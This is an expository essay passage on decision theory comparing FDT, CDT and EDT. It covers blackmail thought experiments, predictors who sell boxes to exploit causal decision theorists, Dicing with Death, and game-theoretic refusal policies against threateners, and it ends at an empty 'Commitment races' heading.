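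Predictions from past behaviour are more troubling, because real blackmailers are likely to use them. Suppose the blackmailer chose her target because he gave in to a bully at school and later to a dishonest landlord. If his procedure recommended refusing her letter, would it also have recommended standing up to the bully? Schwarz asks more generally whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may hold the outputs for other problems fixed. If the target may do so, the blackmailer would still have written, so FDT recommends paying. If he may not, FDT may recommend refusing because of the benefits of a different decision made years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on what, and they call the question of how to construct one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

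MacAskill thinks there is a deeper difficulty, because there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same procedure. A foreign calculator might display the same digits as ours but show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators are computing the same thing if people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but different things if they use it as we do. On this view, whether a blackmailer is running her target's procedure may depend on how we choose to interpret her reasoning, in which case whether he should pay depends on it too.

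### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from how well its followers do. Suppose there are 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, and the blackmailer predicts correctly 99.99% of the time. She writes to 9,999 of the payers, who lose $1,000 each, and to one refuser, who loses $1,000,000. In total, the payers lose almost $10 million and the refusers lose $1 million.

One-boxers use the same kind of argument in Newcomb's problem when they ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" As Yudkowsky and Soares report, David Lewis and James Joyce both answered that the predictor rewards irrationality. The two-boxer was already in a worse situation when she chose, so we shouldn't think less of her for ending up poorer. Applied to blackmail, their answer is that the blackmailer harms people for being ready to make the sensible choice.

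Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes what it is meant to prove. Someone could defend a silly theory in the same way. They imagine a theory that recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards its followers. We could rightly say that this predictor rewards irrationality, because we already know that the theory gives bad advice elsewhere. But in the blackmail case, the dispute is about whether refusing is irrational. The blackmailer also leaves alone anyone who will predictably refuse, whatever his theory or reasons.

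"Why ain'cha rich?" has less force in Mechanical Blackmail than in Newcomb's problem, however. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually end up richer than two-boxers who face the same choice with the same information. Among people who have received the blackmailer's letter, though, a refuser loses 1,000 times as much as a payer. Refusers do better on average only because nearly all of them never receive a letter. Once the letter has arrived, the argument counts against refusing. This is also why an evidential theorist, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, pays the blackmailer.

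The result therefore reverses depending on whether we score a theory by how its followers do in the decisions they face or by how they do over their whole lives, since the theory affects which decisions they face. Schwarz prefers to compare how theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that standard, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. James proposed treating each thought experiment as a software test, which a theory passes if it produces the strategy with the highest score. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

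Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist won't accept that their examples are fair, because the target's loss depends on his answer but also on whether the blackmailer has already started the program, which he can no longer affect. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no exact definition of fairness. For example, someone might punish everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses because of how she acts, but the game still seems unfair to her.

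FDT agents may not always do better, even over a whole life. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe his father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance he would never have been born, so FDT recommends having them.

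Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a life with children at 70 and not existing at 0. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that his father's choice depended on FDT in this way. Under FDT, remaining childless is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and having children is worth 70. If he follows CDT, he treats his existence as already settled, so he remains childless and gets 100.

One commenter complained that the case compares people with different options, since remaining childless means a good life for a CDT agent and no life at all for an FDT agent. But the man exists, and would have a good life if he remained childless. James objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because the father's existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs to have *reason to believe* that his father did. The example also shows that FDT considers more than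 the effects of an agent's own dispositions. Under FDT, a target could similarly have to accept ruin because a blackmailer had studied FDT in general, even if she knew nothing else about him.

FDT can also lead people to give in to demands that a causal theorist would reject. In an example that Schwarz worked out with a commenter, a woman pays a man $20 on Monday for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him pay. She convinces him that she paid the full $20 only because she had just read about FDT and was amused to work out that it would recommend returning the $9. Otherwise she would have paid him $10. Under FDT, he would end up with $11 if he returned the money and $10 if he kept it, so he returns it. Under CDT, he keeps all $20.

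Even if her story is true, a dog walker who follows CDT ends up $9 better off than one who follows FDT. Her payment on Monday depended on what FDT recommends, not on which theory the man follows, so he receives $20 either way. If she made the story up on Friday, an FDT agent who believes it loses the same $9. A CDT agent has no reason to care whether the story is true, but an FDT agent has to investigate claims about why people treated him well in the past. Anyone who can tell such a story convincingly can get money from him.

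Yudkowsky and Soares also ask which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. They think everyone should be glad if she follows FDT, and that it would be odd to hide textbooks from her for fear that she would adopt the correct theory and do worse. MacAskill replies that the answer depends on what the world is like and what the parent knows. If people were burning followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope she followed something else. A parent who knew only that predictors were choosing blackmail victims might hope that she was a refuser, but one who knew that she had already received the letter would hope that she paid.

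CDT and EDT are meant to settle which act is right, whereas most of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments concern which procedure an agent would do best to use. MacAskill compares this distinction to the difference between the rules of chess and advice on how to play. The rules determine who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything we can evaluate, including acts, rules and character. It can then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail, and still wrong to refuse when the letter comes. Lewis said much the same about nuclear deterrence. If the target hasn't become such a person by the time the letter arrives, MacAskill's view, like ordinary CDT, implies that they should send the $1,000.

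## Sellers who predict what the buyer will choose

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller whose predictions lead causal decision theory (CDT) to recommend buying something that loses money on average. A causal decision theorist who pays a blackmailer can say that he was in trouble before he had any choice to make, but this buyer can't, because he could have declined the offer and kept his money.

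### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. Bob may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she predicted he would buy B1, only B2 contains money, and if she predicted he would buy nothing, both do. She and Bob both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. Suppose for now that Bob cannot toss a coin to decide.

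If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 only if the seller mispredicted his choice, so he pays $1 for an average of $0.75. Out of 100 buyers, 75 get an empty box and 25 get $3, so as a group they pay $100 and receive $75. EDT recommends buying nothing because it uses the probability that a box contains money given that the buyer chooses it.

CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p1, p2 and p0 be Bob's probabilities, before he takes his own decision into account, that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. Then

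P(money in B1) = p2 + p0

P(money in B2) = p1 + p0

These add up to 1 + p0, so they can't both be below one half. At least one box is therefore worth $1.50 or more to Bob, at least $0.50 above its price, so CDT recommends buying a box whatever he believes about the prediction. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth only $0.75.

The seller can charge more than $1, because Bob buys at any price below $1.50. At just under $1.50, she gains an average of nearly $0.75 per sale, and Bob pays almost twice what he gets on average. An ordinary monopolist can charge a buyer only up to what the good is worth to him.

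She can also profit with any accuracy above 50%, rather than 75%, by keeping the price at $1 and changing the prize. Bob is certain to buy if the prize is more than $2, because one box has at least a 50% chance of containing it. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is any small positive number, she makes a profit as long as the prize is below 2/(1 − 2ε) dollars.

| Accuracy | Prizes that make Bob buy and earn the seller a profit | Seller's average gain with a prize just above $2 |
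|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 to $2.04 | About $0.02 |
| 60% | $2 to $2.50 | About $0.20 |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | About $0.50 |
| 90% | $2 to $10 | About $0.80 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the case to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people play in patterns that an opponent can exploit. They mention an online program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

Suppose Bob's opponent wins 45% of their rounds and loses 35%, and offers Bob $11 for each round Bob wins if Bob pays $10 for each round he loses. Bob loses an average of $0.65 a round. But whatever his opponent plays, one of Bob's three moves would gain him $11, one would lose him $10 and one would draw. The average across the three moves is a gain of about $0.33, so at least one move must look profitable to him, and under CDT he plays.

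A buyer who follows CDT wouldn't learn to stop after losing repeatedly. Stuart Armstrong devised a similar game in which a player says "zero" or "one", loses 1 if a predictor has guessed his answer, and otherwise gains 3 and leaves. He can also leave at any time. After 1,000 losses, a player who follows CDT still thinks that one of the two answers has at least a 50% chance of winning, so he plays again.

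### A loss the buyer could have declined

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can answer "Why ain'cha rich?" by saying that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers because their opaque box was empty. Two-boxers also still leave with $1,000. A two-boxer who expects the opaque box to be empty wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play, so nobody can use the game to make her poorer than she was before.

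Bob can always decline the Adversarial Offer and keep what he had, so, as Oesterheld and Conitzer stress, he loses money voluntarily. It would be unfair to expect a decision theory always to earn the most, because someone could always reward the followers of a rival theory. But such a reward doesn't make anyone turn down the chance to leave without a loss.

The causal theorist can still use part of her usual answer, because decliners do face better boxes than buyers. Out of 100 people who decline the offer, the seller correctly predicts 75 and fills both of their boxes. Each of those 75 could have bought $3 for $1, so a causal theorist can say that they foolishly left $2 behind. However, this doesn't explain why the buyers lost money on average, since they could have kept their money, and that option was worth as much to them as to the decliners.

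Voluntary losses also give other people a reason to create the situations that produce them. Schwarz wasn't very worried that his ideal agent would miss out on the million in Newcomb's problem, because such situations practically never arise. Hardly anyone has a reason to offer a stranger $1,000,000 for taking one box, but anyone who could predict causal decision theorists well enough could earn a living by selling them boxes.

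### Paying to avoid the offer

Bob loses money on the Adversarial Offer only on average, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about which average matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer Bob the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she says she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay this fee, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

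On Monday, Bob treats his choice on Tuesday like any other future event. He knows that he will follow CDT and buy a box, and that the box will probably be empty. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 if the offer goes ahead, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He has lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

If the boxes cost $1.49 each, he would expect to lose $0.74 on Tuesday and would pay up to that much on Monday.

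A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. Some philosophers require that the bookmaker know no more than the agent. The seller seems to break this rule, but she could have an outside predictor fill the boxes and never look inside them. She would then know exactly as much about them as Bob.

If Bob makes a mistake, it isn't paying the $0.20 on Monday. An evidential decision theorist who knew that she would somehow follow CDT on Tuesday would pay it too. The seller would prefer that Bob refuse, because she would then expect to make $0.25 from him on Tuesday.

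### Tossing a coin

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies. A causal decision theorist could deny that anyone can predict her well enough, dismiss the case as irrelevant, accept CDT's advice, amend CDT, or give up its central idea.

The first reply requires buyers to be completely unpredictable, which most people aren't, since any accuracy above 50% is enough for the seller. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code could run it to see which box it chooses. If only unpredictable agents counted as following CDT, no such program could follow it, a consequence Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

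But suppose that Bob has a coin and the seller can't predict how it will land. If she has put money in only one box and Bob lets the coin choose, he gets $3 half the time, for an average profit of $0.50. An evidential decision theorist with such a coin would toss it.

CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that the money is in B1 and a 40% chance that it is in B2. Then B1 is worth $1.80, B2 is worth $1.20 and a toss is worth $1.50. A toss is always worth the average of the two boxes, so it can't be worth more than both. If the boxes seem equally good, Bob may toss the coin, but CDT also allows him to break ties alphabetically, and the seller can exploit that.

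Some causal theorists might always toss a coin to break a tie. A seller who responded by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicted a toss wouldn't quite succeed, because a buyer who suspects she has predicted one will expect both boxes to be empty and keep his dollar. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty, and that otherwise the money is equally likely to be in either box, each box is worth only $0.30 to him.

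The seller does better if she fills the boxes as before but watches the buyer and removes the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing then causes him to get an empty box and lose $1. Choosing a box without tossing still looks worth at least $0.50 to him, so CDT recommends buying one that way, and the seller makes her usual $0.25.

A buyer could try to randomise in his head, perhaps with a counting rhyme. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who detects this from brain activity, and see no reason to think that detecting it is less realistic than predicting his choice. For people, the two abilities seem different, since someone can discover that a customer usually picks the box on the left without being able to tell what he is thinking. But a computer program may be unable to hide its reasoning from a seller who can inspect it while it runs.

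The seller can also make the prize larger when a buyer suspects that both boxes are empty. If he thinks there is an 80% chance of this, at least one box has, by his estimate, a 10% chance or more of containing the prize. A prize of $11 makes that box worth at least $1.10 to him, so he buys. She profits only if fewer than one in 11 of the boxes she sells contain the prize, so she must predict choices much more accurately than in the original case.

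An unpredictable coin therefore protects Bob if he is willing to use it and the seller can't see it or punish him for using it. CDT permits him to use the coin if he is indifferent between the boxes, but doesn't require it.

### Whether the losses count against the theory

A causal theorist might say that her theory isn't meant for customers of such sellers, just as a car isn't meant to work underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they can't say much against this. But Newcomb's problem involves the same kind of prediction, and philosophers developed CDT partly to handle it. Someone who builds artificial agents with known source code will also want a theory that covers predictable agents.

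She might instead accept the loss and deny that it shows irrationality. Dutch book arguments are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, so this reply would be awkward for anyone they persuaded.

Agents also often have good reasons to disagree with their earlier plans. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist abandons a plan to take one box once she can no longer influence the prediction. When both boxes are transparent, an evidential theorist does the same once she has seen inside them, because her choice is no longer evidence about their contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that neither change happens to Bob between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and he learns nothing about the boxes. His advice changes only because CDT evaluates a present choice differently from a future one.

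Spencer rejects CDT, but in *An argument against causal decision theory* he denies that a sure loss is enough to refute it. In one of his examples, based on Arif Ahmed's work, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. Before looking inside, she must bet on whether he was right. She can risk $75 to win $25 by betting that he was, or risk $25 to win $75 by betting that he wasn't.

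If she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely before she chooses, CDT recommends taking both boxes and then betting that the predictor was right. That combination loses her $15 whatever he predicted. Taking only the opaque box and betting against him would have guaranteed her a $25 gain, but because he is reliable, betting against him would be foolish once she has chosen a box. Spencer compares her earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma who each choose rationally but do badly together.

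His argument against CDT uses a different case, the Frustrater, which he devised with Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If he expected her to take A, he put all of it in B, and if he expected her to take B, he put all of it in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Because the boxes contain $100 in total, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more, so CDT recommends taking a box over the envelope.

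Spencer then gives her a choice between two rooms. She gets $35 in Room 1 and faces the Frustrater in Room 2. If she knows she follows CDT, she expects to choose a box there that is almost certainly empty, so she prefers Room 1. Spencer objects that a rational agent would always rather have a choice that includes a guaranteed $40 than be forced to take $35, because she can trust herself to choose well.

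The prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain this case. If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to contain the $100, both her earlier and her later self value taking a box at $50 and taking the envelope at $40, so they agree that every option in Room 2 is better than the $35 in Room 1. She chooses Room 1 only because, when she predicts her own behaviour, she expects to get an empty box.

Bob's $0.20 payment is open to the same objection. If he thinks B1 and B2 are equally likely to contain the money, then on both Monday and Tuesday he values buying a box at a $0.50 profit and buying nothing at zero. Yet he pays on Monday to avoid choosing. A causal theorist who agrees with Spencer about sure losses still has to explain why Bob should need protection from his own rational choice.

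### Deliberating until nothing changes

The calculation that led Bob to buy a box used the beliefs he held before he began to make up his mind. But if he notices that he is inclined to buy B1, he has evidence that the seller predicted he would buy it.

Suppose he is 80% confident that he will buy B1 and 20% confident that he will buy B2, and that when the seller is wrong, she always predicts the other box. The chance that she predicted B1 is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. B2 is worth $1.95 to him and B1 only $1.05, so he starts to favour B2. If he leans far enough towards B2, B1 will look better again.

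Deliberational versions of CDT, which James Joyce and others have defended, require an agent to take such evidence into account before acting. The agent calculates the value of each option, becomes slightly more inclined towards the best one, revises its beliefs about the prediction, and repeats this until nothing changes. Bob ends up certain to buy a box and equally inclined towards both, each of which is worth $1.50 to him.

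Causal theorists disagree about what Bob may do next. William Harper thought that Bob should in effect choose at random, buying each box with a probability of one half. Joyce allows him to pick either box by any arbitrary method. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) criticizes a related proposal, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, because it often relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility. He tentatively defends Joyce's view. But Joyce's view protects Bob only if the seller can't predict his method. For example, if Bob always picks the left box when he can't decide, he still loses $0.25 on average.

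A causal theorist could also borrow Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once Bob has decided on it. None of Bob's three options meets it. If he has decided on one box, he should think that the other is probably the full one. If he has decided to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full. Letting an unpredictable coin choose a box would be ratifiable, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, because Bob would then have to assume that he was about to pay $1 for an empty box.

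### Dicing with Death

In 2014, Ahmed proposed a case in which paying to use a coin seems obviously right. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will wait for him in the predicted city. For a small fee, a merchant will let the man's destination depend on a coin toss that Death can't predict. The man will almost certainly die if he chooses a city himself, but he has a 50% chance of surviving if he uses the coin.

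Suppose survival is worth 10 to him and death 0, and let x be his probability that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, staying in Damascus is worth 10x, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x), and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. At least one of the cities is always worth 5 or more, so CDT never recommends paying for the coin, however small the fee. Levinstein and Soares take this to show that CDT considers too narrow a range of hypotheses about what depends on what, and they use the case to motivate FDT.

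Schwarz replies in his post *Dicing with death* that CDT doesn't recommend going to either city. A deliberating agent ends up undecided between them, so something other than his reasoning must settle where he goes. How well he does depends on whether Death can predict this any better than he can predict the coin.

| What Death can predict | Average payoff from remaining undecided | Average payoff under EDT |
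|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT appears to do worse only when Death can predict how the man's indecision will end but not how the coin will land. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in this case either. An undecided man would be sure that Death was waiting for him, so any definite choice would look better. But if he were sure he would toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo would look slightly better because it would save him the fee, so he can't settle on anything.

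Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. To explain why, he supposes that the merchant demands both of the man's arms as the fee. If the man is confident that he will use the coin, Death cannot predict where he will go, so the man would have about the same chance of survival if he travelled straight to Aleppo and kept his arms. Perhaps no choice is rational here, and decision theory recommends nothing. Or perhaps it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options, in which case deciding to toss the coin is best.

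Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT by questioning whether Death could have these abilities. Lu argues that a statistical model of the man's past wouldn't cover such an unusual encounter, and that a perfect simulation of his reasoning would end up as undecided as he is. This seems too quick. A complete simulation would include whatever finally makes the man move, such as a habit of turning left, even though he may have no idea which way he will go. A seller could likewise learn a customer's habits by watching him in other shops.

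Lu also tries to explain why people want to use the coin, by comparing two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that picks a direction at random but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, the gadget spoils his forecast, so CDT recommends it. If he chose a side when the kicker walked onto the pitch and has since closed his eyes, the gadget can't affect his choice. Lu thinks using the gadget would then be a mistake, and that people who favour the coin are imagining the first goalkeeper.

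But someone can understand that the goalkeeper's eyes are closed and still use the gadget. Out of 100 kickers who choose a side themselves, one scores, compared with about 50 out of 100 who use the gadget. The causal theorist replies that the kickers who used it could have scored just as often without the scar, but that is true only if the goalkeeper expected them to use it.

### Indecision on Tuesday

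In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz takes a similar approach to the Adversarial Offer. Schwarz points out that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of CDT evaluates Bob's options using the beliefs Bob has before deliberating. In the version Schwarz prefers, Bob can rationally choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility at the time he chooses it. Bob then can't rationally choose B1, choose B2 or decline both, so he should remain undecided.

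If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes an average profit of $0.50 on Tuesday and has no reason to pay the seller on Monday. The buyer then does better than an evidential decision theorist who buys nothing.

If she can predict it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, and if Bob expects to buy nothing, he again has no reason to pay the $0.20. But Schwarz also understands the view that no option is permitted or forbidden in such a case. On that view, paying on Monday makes sense if Bob thinks he will buy a box anyway. Schwarz doesn't find this very worrying, because CDT approves only Monday's payment, as a precaution against buying a box. It doesn't recommend the purchase itself, so it hasn't approved a series of choices that adds up to a sure loss.

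This is a good answer to the objection that CDT recommends a sure loss, but it makes the theory less useful. Bob wants to know whether to buy a box, and the argument that buying nothing is intuitively better isn't part of CDT. By CDT's calculation, someone who has decided to buy nothing should think both boxes are probably full.

Schwarz is more puzzled by a case of Dmitri Gallow's in which intuition doesn't favour any of the unstable options. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has forecast which box she will end up with. He left that box empty and put $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the remaining one.

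Suppose she has taken A. If she decides to keep it, she should think A is empty and B contains $100. If she decides to swap, she should think A contains the debt and B is empty. B is worth $100 more than A in both cases, so CDT recommends paying the $60 to swap. She probably ends up with an empty box and loses $60. An evidential theorist keeps whichever box she took first and breaks even.

Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who ruin a common pasture by each pursuing their own interests. Schwarz objects that this can't happen when everyone cares about the same total, as these two selves do. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem instead. The predictor puts nothing in the box that an evidential theorist takes first and a debt in the box that a causal theorist takes first, so the causal theorist has worse options when she is offered the swap. However, she has those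 worse options because the predictor foresaw that she would pay $60 to swap, and she could still have taken a box and kept it.

### Changing the theory

A causal theorist could avoid paying on Monday by evaluating whole policies. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a "policy-CDT", under which Bob follows on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. A plan to refuse both offers costs nothing, while a plan to pay to cancel costs $0.20, so he doesn't pay. But when Bob compares plans for Tuesday, buying a box still looks better than buying nothing, so he loses $0.25 on average.

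It is also unclear when the policy should begin. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If her policy begins with her first decision, she takes one box, because a commitment on Thursday would have influenced the scan. Without the decision about the peppermint, her policy would begin on Saturday, after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

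Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting Bob have a range of probabilities. Suppose he thinks only that the chance of money in each box is somewhere between 25% and 75%, and judges each option by its worst case. Each box is then worth $0.75 in the worst case, which is less than its price, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more at every probability. But he would be very cautious even when nobody was predicting him. If an honest shopkeeper had put $3 in one of two boxes and Bob had no idea which, he might refuse to pay $1 for either.

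Risk aversion has a similar effect. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that people want to take the envelope in the Frustrater because it is safe. Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory, which lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For example, an agent might square that chance, so that 50% counts as only 25%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25% chance that he expected each box, then each box is worth $31.25 to her. She takes the envelope, which is worth $40, and so has no reason to prefer the room with $35.

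In the Adversarial Offer, an agent who squares probabilities would value a 50% chance of $3 at $0.75 and refuse to pay $1 for it. The seller could be certain of a sale only if the prize were above $4. If she predicts correctly 75% of the time, she makes a profit only if the prize is below $4, so she can no longer be sure of making money from the buyer. But if she is right 90% of the time, any prize between $4 and $10 gives her both a certain sale and a profit. Solomon accepts that risk aversion doesn't help in Dicing with Death, since tossing the coin is no safer than choosing a city.

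Another proposal changes what counts as a cause. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* describes a trap for agents who think of causation as a physical process ordered in time. It claims that CDT avoids the trap when it is based on structural causal models, which represent causation by the sources of variation in a system.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and think that a causal theorist must either change the theory substantially or give up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box and declining the seller's offer. But EDT also recommends sending $1,000 to the predictor in XOR Blackmail, and FDT recommends accepting ruin rather than paying a sufficiently reliable blackmailer $1.

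## Setting a refusal policy when threateners adapt

The calculations for FDT treated the blackmailer's way of choosing targets as fixed. But a threatener who knows how a target responds can change her demands, her methods and her own policy. This matters under any decision theory, because anyone whose policy others can observe or predict has to decide which threats to refuse and how often. That includes a causal decision theorist choosing a policy in advance.

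### How often to refuse

Suppose Alice always uses a timer, so she can't avoid carrying out a threat that Bob has refused. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses. If he refuses with probability r, her average gain in dollars is

1,000(1 − r) − 500r = 1,000 − 1,500r

This is zero when r is 2/3, so she has no reason to threaten someone who she knows will refuse more than two thirds of the time. Random refusals discourage unfair prices in the same way.

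Refusing less often than this is worse for Bob than always paying. If he refuses half the time, a threat still gains Alice $250 on average, so she makes it, and he loses an average of $5,500 instead of $1,000.

The two-thirds figure applies only to a demand of $1,000. If Bob refuses 70% of demands whatever their size, Alice can ask for $1,200 and gain an average of $10. In general, if she demands d dollars and carrying out the threat costs her c dollars, he must refuse more than d/(d + c) of the time to make the threat unprofitable. She can also reduce c, for example by using the device that presses the button after only one refusal in five, which cuts her expected cost per refusal to $100.

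| Alice demands | Bob must refuse more than this if a refusal costs her $500 | If a refusal costs her $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 17% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 67% | 91% |
| $5,000 | 91% | 98% |
| $10,000 | 95% | 99% |

These figures assume that Alice knows Bob's refusal rate, cares only about money, spends nothing to make threats, and gains nothing else by carrying them out. They also assume that she can't stop the timer. If she could, she would lose nothing when Bob refused, so she would have a reason to threaten anyone who sometimes paid. But refusing would then be much less risky for Bob.

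### Threateners who ignore the policy

Some threateners won't respond to Bob's policy, perhaps because they haven't heard of it, don't believe it, or enjoy ruining people who refuse. Let s be their share of all would-be threateners, and suppose the rest threaten only people who pay. If Bob always refuses, he loses an average of s × $10,000 per would-be threatener he meets. If he always pays, they all threaten him and he loses $1,000 each time. Always refusing is therefore better only if s is below 0.1.

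He can do slightly better by refusing just over two thirds of the time. This still deters the threateners who respond to his policy, and when someone threatens him anyway, it costs him about $7,000 on average rather than $10,000. It beats paying if s is below 1/7, or about 0.14. But it can fail if Alice slightly underestimates how often he refuses, because she will threaten him if she thinks he refuses only 60% of the time.

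The limit of 0.1 assumes that every would-be threatener would threaten a known payer. If only half of the responsive ones would do so, paying would cost Bob less, and refusing would be better only if s were below about 0.05. If a reputation for paying attracted twice as many threateners, the limit would be 0.2.

The assumption that s would stay the same whatever the targets did is more doubtful. Suppose there are 100 would-be threateners, each with a different target, and all the targets refuse as long as s is below 0.1. If 11 of the threateners start making threats regardless, they lose $5,500 between them. But the targets then do better by paying, and once they switch, the 100 threateners can collect $100,000. Threateners can therefore gain as a group if enough of them ignore their targets' policies.

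### When both sides choose policies

Suppose that Alice can threaten everyone or only people who she expects will pay.

| | Bob pays | Bob always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only payers | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 |
| Alice threatens everyone | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

If Bob has already settled on refusing, Alice does best to threaten only payers, and he keeps everything. If she has already settled on threatening everyone, he does best to pay. Both pairs of policies are Nash equilibria.

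*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when the threatener, Alice, and her target, Bob, can read each other's source code. Alice might leave Bob alone because she sees that he will refuse, or Bob might pay because he sees that she has committed herself. Some people have argued that if only one of them can predict the other, the *worse* predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor will see the other's commitment and have to accept it.

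Bob might combine the two policies by paying only those threateners who would have threatened him regardless of his policy. If their share is fixed at s, this costs him only $1,000 × s on average. But the exception gives Alice a reason to become such a threatener. She would lose $500 on each target who always refuses and gain $1,000 on each who makes the exception, so she profits if more than a third of targets make it.

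### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

FDT, as its supporters have formulated it, doesn't settle which side should give way. They illustrate the problem with the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $3 and leaves the other with nothing. The nuclear version gives each player a third option, Nuke, which costs both of them $100 if either chooses it.

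Suppose the first player follows CDT, and the second player sees his move before making hers. If she followed CDT too, she would defect whatever he did, so he would also defect and each would get $1. But if she follows FDT and he can predict her, she takes into account how her policy affects his move. Her best policy is to defect if he cooperates and press Nuke if he doesn't. He foresees this and cooperates, because getting nothing is better than losing $100, and she gets $3.

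Now suppose she faces a first player who has worked out how she chooses policies. He arranges to press Nuke unless she adopts the policy of cooperating whatever he does. She sees that every other policy would lose her $100, so she adopts it. He can then defect and take the $3, and she gives in to him just as the causal decision theorist gave in to her.

Supporters of logical decision theories would like to derive a "no-blackmail equilibrium", in which agents make mutually beneficial trades but ignore threats that would hurt both sides, or refuse them often enough that the threatener can't gain. They accept that nobody has yet derived one in a general way from an otherwise attractive theory.

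A very low refusal rate is not enough in this game, because the first player has arranged to press Nuke in response to any policy except unconditional cooperation, including a policy of refusing 1% of the time. Refusing at that rate would otherwise make his threat unprofitable. If he could get $2 from mutual cooperation, the threat gains him $1 when the second player gives in and costs him $102 when she refuses.

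In Mechanical Blackmail, FDT recommends refusing because the blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that the target will pay. Here, the second player takes the first player's strategy as given and considers only how the first player would respond to each of her policies. She could justify refusing if he had adopted his strategy only because he predicted that she would give in. But he could equally hope that she would give in because she predicted his strategy.

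### Commitment races

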